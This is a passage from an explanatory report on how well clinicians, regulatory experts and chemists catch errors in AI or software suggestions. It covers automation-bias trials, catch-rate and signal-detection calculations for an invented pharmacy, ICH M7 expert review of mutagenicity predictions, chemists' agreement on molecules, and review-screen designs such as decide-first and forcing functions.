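Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, confirms that they planned to measure this from the start. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A confident wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague or in a referral letter may also mislead a doctor. If the drop would be just as large in those cases, the trial has found no effect specific to AI.

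The objection is correct for this trial, because no group received the same wrong diagnoses from a human source. The trial therefore can't show whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine. It also had no group without advice. The 14-point difference is between doctors given wrong advice and doctors given right advice, so some of it may come from ChatGPT helping the control group. *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* summarizes a separate argument by Rodman and Zwaan that researchers should test whether a doctor with AI does better than human reasoning alone. That comparison would show how much of the difference is harm from wrong advice, but not whether a colleague's wrong advice would do the same harm.

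Other experiments do show that wrong advice can be worse than no advice. Lyell and colleagues' students did worse with faulty warnings than with no warnings. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration in novice medical students* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 111 students. Compared with no explanation, misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy and correct ones did not significantly improve it, so most of the difference between good and bad advice came from the harm done by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were also less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI.

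There is less evidence that it matters whether the advice comes from a machine. Festor and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's final decisions significantly more than human advice did. If that holds generally, AI errors should do more damage than the same errors from a colleague. But AI advice could be more persuasive overall without being more persuasive when it is wrong, and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are asking about wrong advice.

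Much of the disagreement is about what "automation bias" means. As defined earlier, it doesn't require machines to be worse than colleagues. The drug-reference logs are good evidence of it, because they record people searching less when the software is on. The diagnostic scores are weaker evidence, since a doctor could have searched diligently and still found the wrong diagnosis convincing. Researchers could resolve much of the disagreement by giving doctors the same wrong dose, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a consultant, and measuring how much each group checked it.

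The pharmacy's remedy depends on which explanation is right, though the difference matters little to the patient. If people defer specifically to machines, clearly marking AI-drafted orders should help. If they defer to any trusted source, the mark won't be enough, because the pharmacist may also defer to the senior doctor's signature on the order.

### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares the experiments. A dash means that the published summaries by Ashoo, Medical Economics and PcMED Project omit that detail.

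| Experiment | Type of error | Time | Order of judgement | Share wrong | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Extreme drug or fluid dose | About 7 minutes a patient | Own dose first, then the AI's | 33% | 83% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Planted errors in diagnostic advice | 75 minutes for 6 cases | Doctor decides whether to consult the AI | 50% | About 62% (estimate) |
| Biro and colleagues | Wrong or missing advice in a message | — | AI draft first | 22% | 33% |
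| Lyell and colleagues | No warning about a dangerous drug | Median of 2¾ minutes for 3 drugs, 5½ for 8 | Student enters each drug, then any warning appears | 50% of patients with warnings on | 22% (51% with warnings off) |
| GPT-4o study reported by Ashoo | Hallucinations in medical text | — | — | — | 16% |

The experiments are too few and too different from one another to establish how much the factor in each column contributes, but some explanations fit the pattern better than others.

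The type of error could explain the difference. An intensive-care doctor can recognize an extreme dose from the number alone, especially after examining the patient. To catch the ketoacidosis, a physician had to notice an omission in a reassuring and mostly sensible reply. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, also describes omissions as especially hard to spot. It also reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often produce sentences that make no sense, so this may be close to the easiest kind of review.

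A study of mammograms suggests that plausible but wrong suggestions can mislead clinicians even when they can see the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

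Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the last 40 mammograms, almost the same share as in the sepsis simulation. Even the most experienced radiologists resisted fewer than half of the wrong ratings, while the intensive-care doctors stopped more than four-fifths of the unsafe doses. A high share of wrong suggestions therefore doesn't guarantee that clinicians will catch most of them. The radiologists' longer initial run of correct suggestions may have contributed to their lower catch rate, since the intensive-care doctors were guaranteed only one safe case before the first unsafe one.

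The catch rates in the table generally do not track the share of suggestions that were wrong. Half the cases in the diagnostic trial were flawed, and half the patients with active warnings in the prescribing experiment received wrong ones, but the catch rates were far apart. Every known share was at least 22%, so none of these experiments shows what happens in a pharmacy where 1% of the suggestions are dangerous. Medical Economics reports that Biro and colleagues suspected even their mix had made the physicians less vigilant, because most drafts were fine.

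Time explains the differences in catch rates less well than it first appears to. The doctors in the diagnostic trial had more time per case than those in the sepsis simulation, but probably did worse. The students spent less than a minute on each drug, but the catch rate at the same pace was more than twice as high with the warnings off. Longer drug lists and interruptions did not detectably change how often the students were misled by wrong warnings, though Lyell and colleagues caution that their long and short lists may not have differed enough in difficulty to reveal an effect.

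The catch rate was highest in the only experiment where everyone recorded a decision first, but that experiment also had the most glaring errors, so it can't show how much the order of judgement contributed. Trials that change only the order of judgement or only the display provide better evidence, as do trials of warning cues, such as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A later section covers these trials.

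### The rates applied to the pharmacy

If reviewers at the invented pharmacy behaved exactly like the intensive-care doctors, they would stop 83% of the 5 dangerous suggestions each day, or about 4, and 29% of the 495 sound ones, or about 144. They would reject about 148 suggestions a day, nearly a third of the AI's total, and about 1 rejection in 36 would be justified.

In the simulation itself, well over half of the rejections were justified (about 63 of 107). The doctors' behavior is the same in both calculations, and only the base rate has changed. In general:

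**share of rejections that are justified = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ [(base rate × catch rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false rejection rate)]**

With a base rate of one-third, this gives 59%. With a base rate of 1%, it gives 2.8%.

No pharmacy could run this way for long. Each rejection means a phone call to a doctor, and 35 out of 36 doctors would be right to say the order was fine. The reviewers would probably start rejecting fewer orders, either because a manager told them to or because they were tired of being wrong. They would then catch a smaller share of the dangerous suggestions too.

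Signal-detection theory, mentioned earlier as a way to describe oversight, gives a rough idea of how far it would fall. The theory separates how well a reviewer can tell dangerous suggestions from sound ones and how readily she rejects. It measures the former with an index called *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"):

***d′* = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)**

Here *z* converts a percentage into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who rejects sound and dangerous suggestions equally often has a *d′* of 0, which is complete rubber-stamping.

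For the intensive-care doctors, *d′* is 0.95 − (−0.55), or about 1.5. With the warnings off, the students in Lyell and colleagues' study caught 51% of the dangerous drugs and dropped 7% of the comparable safe ones, which also gives a *d′* of about 1.5. The tasks were too different to show that the students are as skilled as the doctors, but the comparison suggests that much of the gap between the doctors' 83% catch rate and the students' 51% could reflect readiness to reject rather than ability to detect.

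The fairly good pharmacist in the first section caught 80% of the dangerous suggestions and rejected 4% of the sound ones. Her *d′* is about 2.6, far above either group's. If the intensive-care doctors kept the same *d′* but cut their false rejections to 4%, they would catch about 40% of the dangerous suggestions.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Dangerous suggestions that get through each day | Sound suggestions rejected each day |
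|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates as the intensive-care doctors | 83% | 29% | 0.9 | 144 |
| Same ability, fewer rejections | 40% | 4% | 3 | 20 |
| Pharmacist in the first section | 80% | 4% | 1 | 20 |

The 40% is only an illustration, because it depends on the bell curves fitting and on counting every rejected safe dose as a failure to tell safe from unsafe. Some of those rejections were reasonable disagreements about sepsis. A pharmacist checking a drug with clear dosing rules may have a much higher *d′*. Even so, hospitals should be wary of any catch rate that a vendor or researcher quotes without the false rejection rate.

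Other differences between the simulation and a working pharmacy would tend to lower the catch rate. The pharmacist could not spend 7 minutes on each of 500 suggestions a day, because that would take more than 58 hours. She would usually see the AI's dose before forming her own opinion. Many dangerous doses would be ordinary ones given to the wrong patient, like the full anticoagulant dose for the man whose kidneys had failed overnight. No experimenter would be watching the pharmacist, and she would have no reason to expect a planted error.

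Other differences make reviewers more likely to catch errors in practice than in a study. Reviewers have more reason to be careful with real patients than with invented ones. An experienced pharmacist knows drugs better than a medical student does, and over several months she may learn which mistakes a particular system tends to make, which nobody could learn in a session with six cases.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all of those they sent. That looks more careful than the behavior Biro and colleagues saw, but some physicians in that study edited faulty drafts without removing the error. A hospital therefore can't tell from a high editing rate how many errors its staff caught.

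*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which the researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying an AI's assessments. They trained a classifier to distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that clinic, but much weaker evidence that doctors catch errors, because the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot or had agreed with it because it was right.

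## How well scientists judge AI-proposed molecules and experiments

In the hospital experiments, researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, usually because they had planted the errors. When a chemist reviews an AI-proposed molecule, usually nobody knows yet whether it could become a drug, and making and testing it may take months. A pharmacist's wrong rejection comes to light when the doctor calls to complain, but a chemist's will probably never be discovered, because chemists don't make the molecules they reject.

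A chemist can test a compound with an assay, a laboratory test that measures a particular property, whereas a pharmacist can't give a patient a dose to see whether it is dangerous. An assay can reveal things that no one could see in a drawing of the molecule. Experts are fairly good at judging whether a compound damages DNA, which an assay can largely settle. They do much worse, or at least disagree much more, when judging whether a compound is worth pursuing.

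### Overruling the computer on drug impurities

Manufacturing a drug leaves traces of other chemicals in it. Some of these impurities can damage DNA and cause mutations, which may lead to cancer. The standard check is the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a chemical and looks for mutations. But *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* (Honma, 2025) explains that companies often can't isolate or make enough of an impurity to test it. ICH M7, a guideline from 2014, therefore lets them use computer predictions. Honma describes it as the first international guideline to accept such predictions in place of biological tests for assessing risks to human health.

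The prediction software is older than LLMs and works from the impurity's chemical structure. One kind of model applies expert-written rules about molecular fragments that tend to react with DNA. The other finds statistical patterns in past Ames results. Together, their predictions suggest what the company should do, and the dangerous suggestion is to treat a mutagenic impurity as harmless.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (2023) sets out the procedure:

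1. The company searches databases and published studies for test results on the impurity.
2. If it finds no adequate results, it runs one model of each kind.
3. If neither model finds a suspicious fragment, the company may treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without testing it.
4. "If warranted", an expert reviews the predictions, whether they are positive, negative, conflicting or inconclusive, and gives reasons for the final conclusion.
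5. If a concern remains, the company either keeps the impurity below a strict limit or runs an Ames test. A properly conducted negative test overrules any concern based on structure.

For a drug that people take for more than ten years, the usual limit for a mutagenic impurity is 1.5 micrograms a day. In theory, exposure at this limit adds less than one cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime, and the guideline describes the real increase as probably much smaller. A missed impurity is therefore much less immediately dangerous than a wrong anticoagulant dose, though it can reach everyone who takes the drug.

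The third step deserves the most attention because it makes human review optional even when both models miss the same hazard. Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018), in *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, ran such models on 15,886 chemicals from company collections that already had Ames results. About 17% of all the chemicals were mutagenic, compared with about 8% of those that both models cleared, so agreement between the models roughly halved the risk.

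The models have improved since then. According to Honma, many now average about 85% accuracy, whereas in 2014 some detected fewer than half of the mutagens among new kinds of chemicals. But these figures measure different things. In a collection where 17% of chemicals are mutagenic, a model that cleared every chemical would be 83% accurate and detect no mutagens. A company choosing software therefore needs to know what share of mutagens it detects.

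### What the expert adds

*In silico methods combined with expert knowledge rule out mutagenic potential* (Dobo, Greene and colleagues, 2012) surveyed eight drug companies about compounds that the companies had judged non-mutagenic from their structure and later put through the Ames test. Of 566 compounds that software alone had cleared, 531 (94%) proved non-mutagenic, as did 403 (99%) of 408 that had also passed an expert's review. Expert review thus went with a drop in the share of mutagens among cleared compounds from 6% to 1%.

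The two totals come from partly different sets of companies, so some of the gap could reflect the companies and not the review. Five companies reported both figures, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Company | Compounds cleared by software | Mutagens among them | Mutagens still cleared after expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 66 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 196 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 5 | 2 |
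| 6 | 50 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 402 | 31 | 5 |

Experts at these companies stopped 26 of the 31 mutagens, a catch rate of 84%. They seem to have rejected no harmless compounds, since each company cleared the same number of these before and after the review. This assumes that both counts cover the same compounds, which is very likely given the matching numbers. The intensive-care doctors in the sepsis simulation had a similar catch rate but also stopped 29% of the safe doses.

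This clean record calls for some caution. Company 4 supplied 16 of the 26 catches. Its experts had originally worked with a different program, and the company reran the compounds through its new software before reporting the results. Its row therefore doesn't compare the experts with the predictions they saw at the time. Without Company 4, the catch rate is 10 out of 15, or 67%. The companies also didn't select the tested compounds at random.

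Besides using the software's answer, the experts searched databases, looked up test results for similar compounds in their company's own files, or asked a medicinal chemist how a change in structure would affect reactivity, depending on the company. Three companies reported that their experts had flagged boronic acids that the software missed, and two reported the same for certain aromatic amines. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowledge that the software lacked. A reviewer with only the information available to the software and two minutes per compound is unlikely to match these results.

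A negative predictive value also depends heavily on the proportion of mutagens in the set. *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment*, a white paper that informed the drafting of M7, reports values of at least 78% for software at every participating company, often above 90% with an expert. Dobo and colleagues estimate that as many as 20% to 25% of manufacturing intermediates and impurities may be mutagenic. In such a set, clearing every compound without review would give a negative predictive value of 75% to 80%.

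### When experts change the prediction

Amberg and colleagues describe a later analysis of 519 impurities by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2016 and 2017, in which experts' conclusions matched the models' combined prediction 87% of the time. Experts changed 2.1% of the negative predictions to positive and 4.2% of the positive ones to negative. When the models gave no clear answer, experts judged 61% of cases negative and 11% positive, and left 28% unresolved.

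The FDA's experts changed only 2.1% of the models' negative predictions. If 8% of the impurities that the models cleared were mutagens, as in the company collections, the experts could have caught at most about a quarter of them. The actual share of mutagens may well have been lower, since the FDA used software from three suppliers. The number of changed predictions alone is not enough to calculate a catch rate.

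A larger FDA study of 1,002 impurities, which Lhasa Limited's *Is expert review an essential step when assessing mutagenic potential* summarizes, has the same problem. Lhasa sells one of the three models the FDA used. Experts overturned 26% of the predictions and resolved 91% of the equivocal ones. They downgraded 24% from positive and upgraded 4.6% from negative. The study checked the results against known Ames data for only 36 compounds, so the evidence that the experts' changes improved accuracy is weak.

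The direction of the changes also matters, because an M7 expert can actively cause harm by dismissing a correct warning, whereas a pharmacy reviewer can at worst let a dangerous suggestion through. A company also has a reason to want a warning dismissed, since it then avoids the test or tighter control that a flagged impurity requires. The FDA's reviewers don't pay for those tests, so their downgrades are somewhat more reassuring than a company's would be.

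Expert judgment should help most when the models are unreliable, and they often are. Greene, Dobo and colleagues (2015), in *A practical application of two in silico systems*, tested commercial software on 801 chemicals and found that individual systems detected 48% to 68% of the mutagens. When they combined two systems, nearly a third of the predictions conflicted. Amberg and colleagues report that 18% of the impurities in new drugs approved in 2016 and 2017 contained structures unlike anything a model had data on. Companies used expert knowledge to deal with 70% of these impurities, tested or controlled 21%, tried another model for 6%, and did nothing further about 3%.

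*The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* (Foster, Fowkes and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 compounds that workshop organizers had picked because they expected the models to struggle with them. Eight were mutagenic. The two models together flagged 3 of these, cleared 3 and reached no conclusion on 2. After expert review, 5 were flagged, 2 were cleared and 1 was undecided. The models had also wrongly flagged 6 of the 9 non-mutagenic compounds, which the experts reduced to 3. Expert review therefore reduced both kinds of error, but 17 compounds is a small sample, and Foster and colleagues all work for Lhasa, which makes both models.

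The worked cases are more useful than the totals because they show what the experts did. For one compound, the rule-based model gave a warning about a group of atoms that can release formaldehyde, while the statistical model predicted no mutations, with 58% confidence. The experts looked up the examples behind that prediction and found that none contained the group. They kept the warning, and the Ames test confirmed it.

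In another case, the statistical model predicted that a compound would cause mutations, but with only 7% confidence. The mutagenic examples behind this prediction all contained other reactive groups that the new compound lacked, and the most similar example was harmless. The experts dismissed the warning, again correctly. For a third compound, the key group was new to both models. The experts reasoned that chemists use the compound because it is so reactive, so it might also react with DNA, and it did turn out to be mutagenic.

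In the first two cases, the experts asked whether the software's evidence applied to the molecule they were reviewing. They could do this only because the software showed the examples it had relied on. If an LLM's output states only that a molecule is safe, the reviewer has no comparable evidence to examine.

The Ames test can also give false positives. Foster and colleagues left three further compounds out of their count because they are carboxylic acid halides, whose results depend on the solvent. A common laboratory solvent reacts with these compounds to form a different, mutagenic substance, so the bacteria mutate even if the original compound is harmless. Someone who understands the chemistry has to check for this problem before the test result is used to overrule anyone's judgment.

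Although expert review is important under ICH M7, the guideline describes no specific strategy for it, according to *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*. *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop* says that Japanese scientific societies held a workshop in 2016 because there was too little scientific agreement on how to conduct the review.

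Several groups have since proposed procedures for expert review, and Lhasa has built common arguments into its software. *Assessing the utility of common arguments used in expert review* reports that a fairly small number of these arguments may correctly resolve many cases. Using them should make reviews faster and more consistent. But an expert who accepts the software's argument for dismissing its own warning may no longer be an independent check. A company that uses these arguments should measure how often its experts reject them.

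### Whether a molecule is worth making

Medicinal chemists, who design and choose potential drug molecules, face a much less definite question when they screen candidates. *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) tested chemists' consistency during a real purchasing program at the drug company Pharmacia. In 2002, thirteen chemists reviewed about 22,000 compounds, divided into 11 lists, and removed any they considered undesirable. Without telling them, the researchers added the same 250 compounds to every list. A very experienced senior chemist had already rejected all 250.

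The chemists were not very consistent in which compounds they rejected, so whether a compound was rejected depended partly on who reviewed it. This doesn't show that they were worse than the senior chemist, since no experiment had established that the senior chemist's rejections were right. Lajiness and colleagues add that rejecting a compound effectively removes similar ones from consideration too, so a single arbitrary decision can exclude a whole family of compounds.

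In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) investigated why chemists differ. They asked 19 chemists to review about 4,000 fragments, small molecules that serve as starting points for drugs, and select the ones they would be willing to develop. According to Chemistry World, individual chemists accepted from 7% to 97% of the fragments, with an average of 45%. At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the set, choosing to pursue 1% and reject 7%.

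If 19 people each accepted 45% of the fragments at random, three-quarters of them would agree on about 3% of the fragments. The chemists agreed on only slightly more. They agreed mostly about bad fragments, which suggests that a panel of chemists may be more useful for vetoing molecules than for choosing the best ones.

Kutchukian and colleagues built a statistical model of each chemist's choices and could predict most of them fairly well, so the chemists weren't choosing at random. A chemist typically relied on only one or two properties, such as size or the arrangement of rings. Chemists often used the same properties but wanted different values. For example, one favored simple structures with one or two separate rings, while another disliked these and preferred certain sets of three fused rings.

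Chemists also thought they used more criteria than they did, and were often unaware of the ones that mattered statistically. This is a problem for any review that relies on written reasons. A stated reason can still be useful if a colleague can check it. Under M7, for example, someone else can look up the similar compounds that the expert cites, whereas a reason like "unattractive structure" gives them nothing to look up.

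More recently, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, simplified the task. They showed chemists at the drug company Novartis two molecules at a time and asked which they preferred. In all, 35 chemists took part and made more than 5,000 choices. In two preliminary rounds, the researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Its formula is:

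**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. With two options and chance agreement of 50%, two chemists would choose the same molecule about 70% of the time in the first round and 66% in the second. When the researchers repeated some pairs, the average kappa between a chemist's earlier and later choices was about 0.60 in both rounds. Individual chemists repeated roughly 79% to 100% of their choices, though some of that agreement would have occurred by chance.

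Chemists agreed with themselves more than with each other, but they did not always repeat their own choices. Choung and colleagues suggest that personal experience decided the close choices. The task also encouraged quick answers based on feeling, and chemists who had data on each molecule and time to discuss it might agree more. Agreement also seems to depend on how precise the question is. In earlier studies that Kutchukian and colleagues review, chemists generally agreed more on how easy a compound would be to make than on how drug-like it was.

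These studies measured whether chemists agreed, not whether their choices succeeded, so we can't tell from them which chemist was right. Two chemists may agree because they share a prejudice, and one who dissents may have noticed something the others missed. A research group that uses AI to propose molecules would therefore do better to reserve expert review for specific objections that someone can check, such as an unstable group or an impossible synthesis. It could then test a varied selection of the remaining molecules, including a few that the reviewers disliked, to learn how many good candidates its reviewers reject.

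Choung and colleagues also trained a model on the chemists' choices and used it to steer a program that generates new molecules. The molecules the model favored looked like reasonable drugs, while those it disfavored had long floppy chains and reactive groups. The researchers found it useful to limit how far the program optimized the score. Such a model can screen far more molecules than any chemist could, but it reproduces the chemists' taste, so it can't serve as an independent check on their judgment.

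*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* later used 1,000 of these choices to test whether leading LLMs choose the same molecules as professional chemists. Low agreement is hard to interpret, because an LLM that agreed with a chemist 70% of the time would match them about as often as another chemist does.

*The Chemical Imitation Game* defends human intuition on the ground that experienced chemists weigh much more than a molecule's resemblance to known drugs, including whether they can make it affordably, how the body will break it down and whether it could be patented. That may well describe a project team at its best, but Kutchukian and colleagues' chemists mostly used one or two criteria as they worked through thousands of structures. Chemists who can weigh many factors may therefore not do so when they review hundreds of molecules in a day.

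### When an AI proposes the experiment

LLM-based systems now propose whole lines of research. Robin and Kosmos search the literature, analyze data and form hypotheses. Google's AI co-scientist generates and ranks hypotheses for a goal that a scientist sets. Their output is harder to review than a list of molecules because it mixes several kinds of claim. A reviewer can check a statement about a published paper by reading the paper, and a calculation by rerunning it. She can't look up an interpretation that connects the two, so she has to decide whether the evidence supports it and what else could explain the result.

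When experts grade a sample of AI-generated statements, they measure how often the statements are wrong. They don't measure how often a scientist catches errors in ordinary work, when nobody has asked her to grade each sentence. A vendor may report the error rate as if it established the catch rate. LabSafety Bench, which tests whether LLMs recognize laboratory hazards, is similarly limited. A poor score is a good reason to review a model's protocols, but it doesn't measure whether the reviewer will notice what the model missed.

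A laboratory protocol can leave out a necessary step without looking wrong. Suppose an LLM takes a published reaction and multiplies every quantity by 20. The arithmetic is right and each step looks familiar, but a larger vessel loses heat more slowly relative to its contents, and the protocol doesn't include extra cooling. A chemist who checks only the quantities will approve it, because the omission becomes apparent only when the reviewer asks what changes at the larger scale.

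An assay can't replace review for hazards like this, because running the experiment causes the harm. A reviewer can approve cheap, safe tests of many doubtful hypotheses and judge them by the results, but she should be much stricter with a doubtful procedure that could injure someone on its first run.

In 2025, the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse used Robin, an AI system it had built, to look for treatments for an eye disease. Robin proposed drugs and experiments and interpreted the data, while scientists carried out the laboratory work. Requiring a person to perform each experiment is a real barrier, but performing an experiment is different from reviewing it. Someone following a protocol may notice that a step is impractical without asking whether the experiment makes sense or whether the analysis supports the next experiment.

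In a laboratory where robots do the work, even this barrier disappears unless an approval step replaces it. Approval is most obviously needed before a new procedure runs for the first time, before the system orders a material it hasn't used, and before a change in scale. Routine repeats within approved limits need less attention, and software can enforce the limits. A person should also approve the interpretation of a result before the system builds further experiments on it, since one wrong conclusion can misdirect months of work.

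### Correct suggestions that a reviewer should refuse

In all the reviews described so far, reviewers look for mistakes. In a review for misuse, they look for people who intend harm or whose work could make it easier for others to cause harm. A scientifically correct suggestion can still be dangerous because someone could misuse it. An expert who checks only its accuracy will approve it, and will do so more readily when the science is better.

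A pharmacist who corrects a dosing error protects the patient, but a scientist who corrects an error in a plan to hurt people advances the plan. A misuse reviewer therefore needs to be able to refuse or escalate a request without explaining how to improve it.

Reviewing for misuse also requires different information. The M7 expert can judge largely from a molecule's structure whether it causes mutations, but the misuse reviewer needs to know who wants the molecule, for what purpose, and whether that purpose explains the quantity and properties requested. A model that predicts toxicity can help a chemist avoid toxic molecules or find them, and its output may look the same in both cases. Someone can also split a harmful project into requests that each look ordinary, so a reviewer who sees them one at a time may be unable to recognize the project.

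Malicious requests are presumably also much rarer than dangerous doses. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, and a reviewer catches 90% of malicious requests while wrongly rejecting 1% of legitimate ones. Only about 1 rejection in 1,100 would be justified, by the formula in the previous section. It therefore makes more sense to reserve human review for a narrow set of sensitive subjects and to give the reviewer the requester's history and affiliation. Checks on orders for materials or equipment offer another chance to stop a harmful project, even if the request to the AI looked harmless.

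Existing institutional reviews cover some AI-proposed experiments. In the United States, institutional biosafety committees review much of the work with engineered genetic material, and separate committees review research on people and on animals. They generally approve a project before it starts, and researchers have to return for approval of significant changes. An AI system that redesigns an experiment every night can easily go beyond what a committee approved, so someone has to compare its suggestions with the approved protocol. These committees may never review purely computational work.

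Federal policy on research with dangerous pathogens is less settled. A May 2025 executive order called for the government to revise or replace its 2024 policy, so a laboratory in late 2026 should confirm which requirements are in force before relying on an older checklist. The second revision of M7, which covers drug impurities, took effect in Europe in September 2023. Honma describes a third revision, which will set limits for N-nitrosamines, a particularly potent group of carcinogens, according to their structure. M7 addresses accidental contamination of medicines, so it gives an expert no reason to ask why someone wants the compound.

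## What to show the reviewer, and in what order

The chemists who reviewed drug impurities could challenge a prediction because the software showed them the compounds it was based on. The designer of a pharmacist's review screen also has to choose what evidence to show, whether the pharmacist sees the AI's dose before or after forming her own opinion, whether to flag doubtful suggestions, and how much work it takes to approve a suggestion. All of these measures take time, and some popular ones have little evidence behind them.

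### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In a decide-first review, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the suggestion. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency for a first number or idea to influence later judgements. A pharmacist who has just read "80 mg" may start looking for reasons why 80 mg is right.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the effect of order. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a partner. Twenty-seven saw the AI's diagnoses and recommended next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and either revised their answers or kept them.

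Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%, up from 75% before they consulted the AI. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

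The trial measured average quality, without planted errors, so its result may not count against decide-first review as a way to catch errors. The AI did better than the unaided doctors, so a doctor who relied on it would usually do better, even if she also accepted more of its rare errors.

Deciding first also didn't fully protect doctors from bad advice. After they saw the AI's answer, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

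The clearest drawback of deciding first is the extra time. Decide-first cases took 57 seconds longer on average, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. At those rates, reviewing 500 suggestions a day would take an extra 8 to 13 hours. Choosing a dose is much quicker than working out a diagnosis, but even 10 extra seconds per suggestion would add 83 minutes a day.

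A pharmacy can reduce this burden by asking the pharmacist for a rough answer, such as "full dose", "reduced dose" or "none", and only for drugs that can do serious harm. Recording the answer also means that if the pharmacist chooses "reduced dose" and the AI proposes the full dose, software can hold the order automatically, so nobody has to notice the conflict.

### Forcing people to think

Deciding first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. Other examples are checklists and enforced pauses. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions on 199 people recruited online, using an AI that gave some wrong answers.

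Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. In the forcing designs, people answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

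| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | — | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. People without AI still did far better on the same meals, which suggests that many of those with AI could have found the right answer themselves.

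Across all meals, the forcing designs brought almost no improvement. They helped on the quarter of suggestions that were wrong, but the averages in the table imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If a pharmacist's behavior changed by the same amounts, she would catch about one more dangerous suggestion a day and handle about 25 more sound ones wrongly. The pharmacy might accept that for a drug that can kill, but probably not for a laxative.

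The experiment found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so it doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay. But a 30-second delay on every suggestion would take the pharmacy more than four hours a day and leave no record of what the pharmacist thought.

People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chooses its review screen by asking staff which they prefer may therefore pick the less safe one. In Everett and colleagues' trial, at least 96% of the doctors in each group enjoyed working with the tool, so their opinions wouldn't have helped to choose between the two orders either.

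Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who enjoy it less on the full task, which included finding the best replacement. Both groups improved at spotting the right ingredient.

These were laypeople earning $2.50 for a task that took about 15 minutes. Pharmacists have more knowledge and more reason to care, but they also repeat the task for years. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether people begin to treat the extra step as a formality, as a pharmacist would by recording "full dose" out of habit before seeing each suggestion.

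### Keeping the second opinion independent

The decide-first doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial gave the AI their own answers, which it was instructed to disregard. The researchers compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given them, and in 3% when it had not. Many of the decide-first doctors therefore received a second opinion that partly copied their own, which may have reduced the benefit of deciding first.

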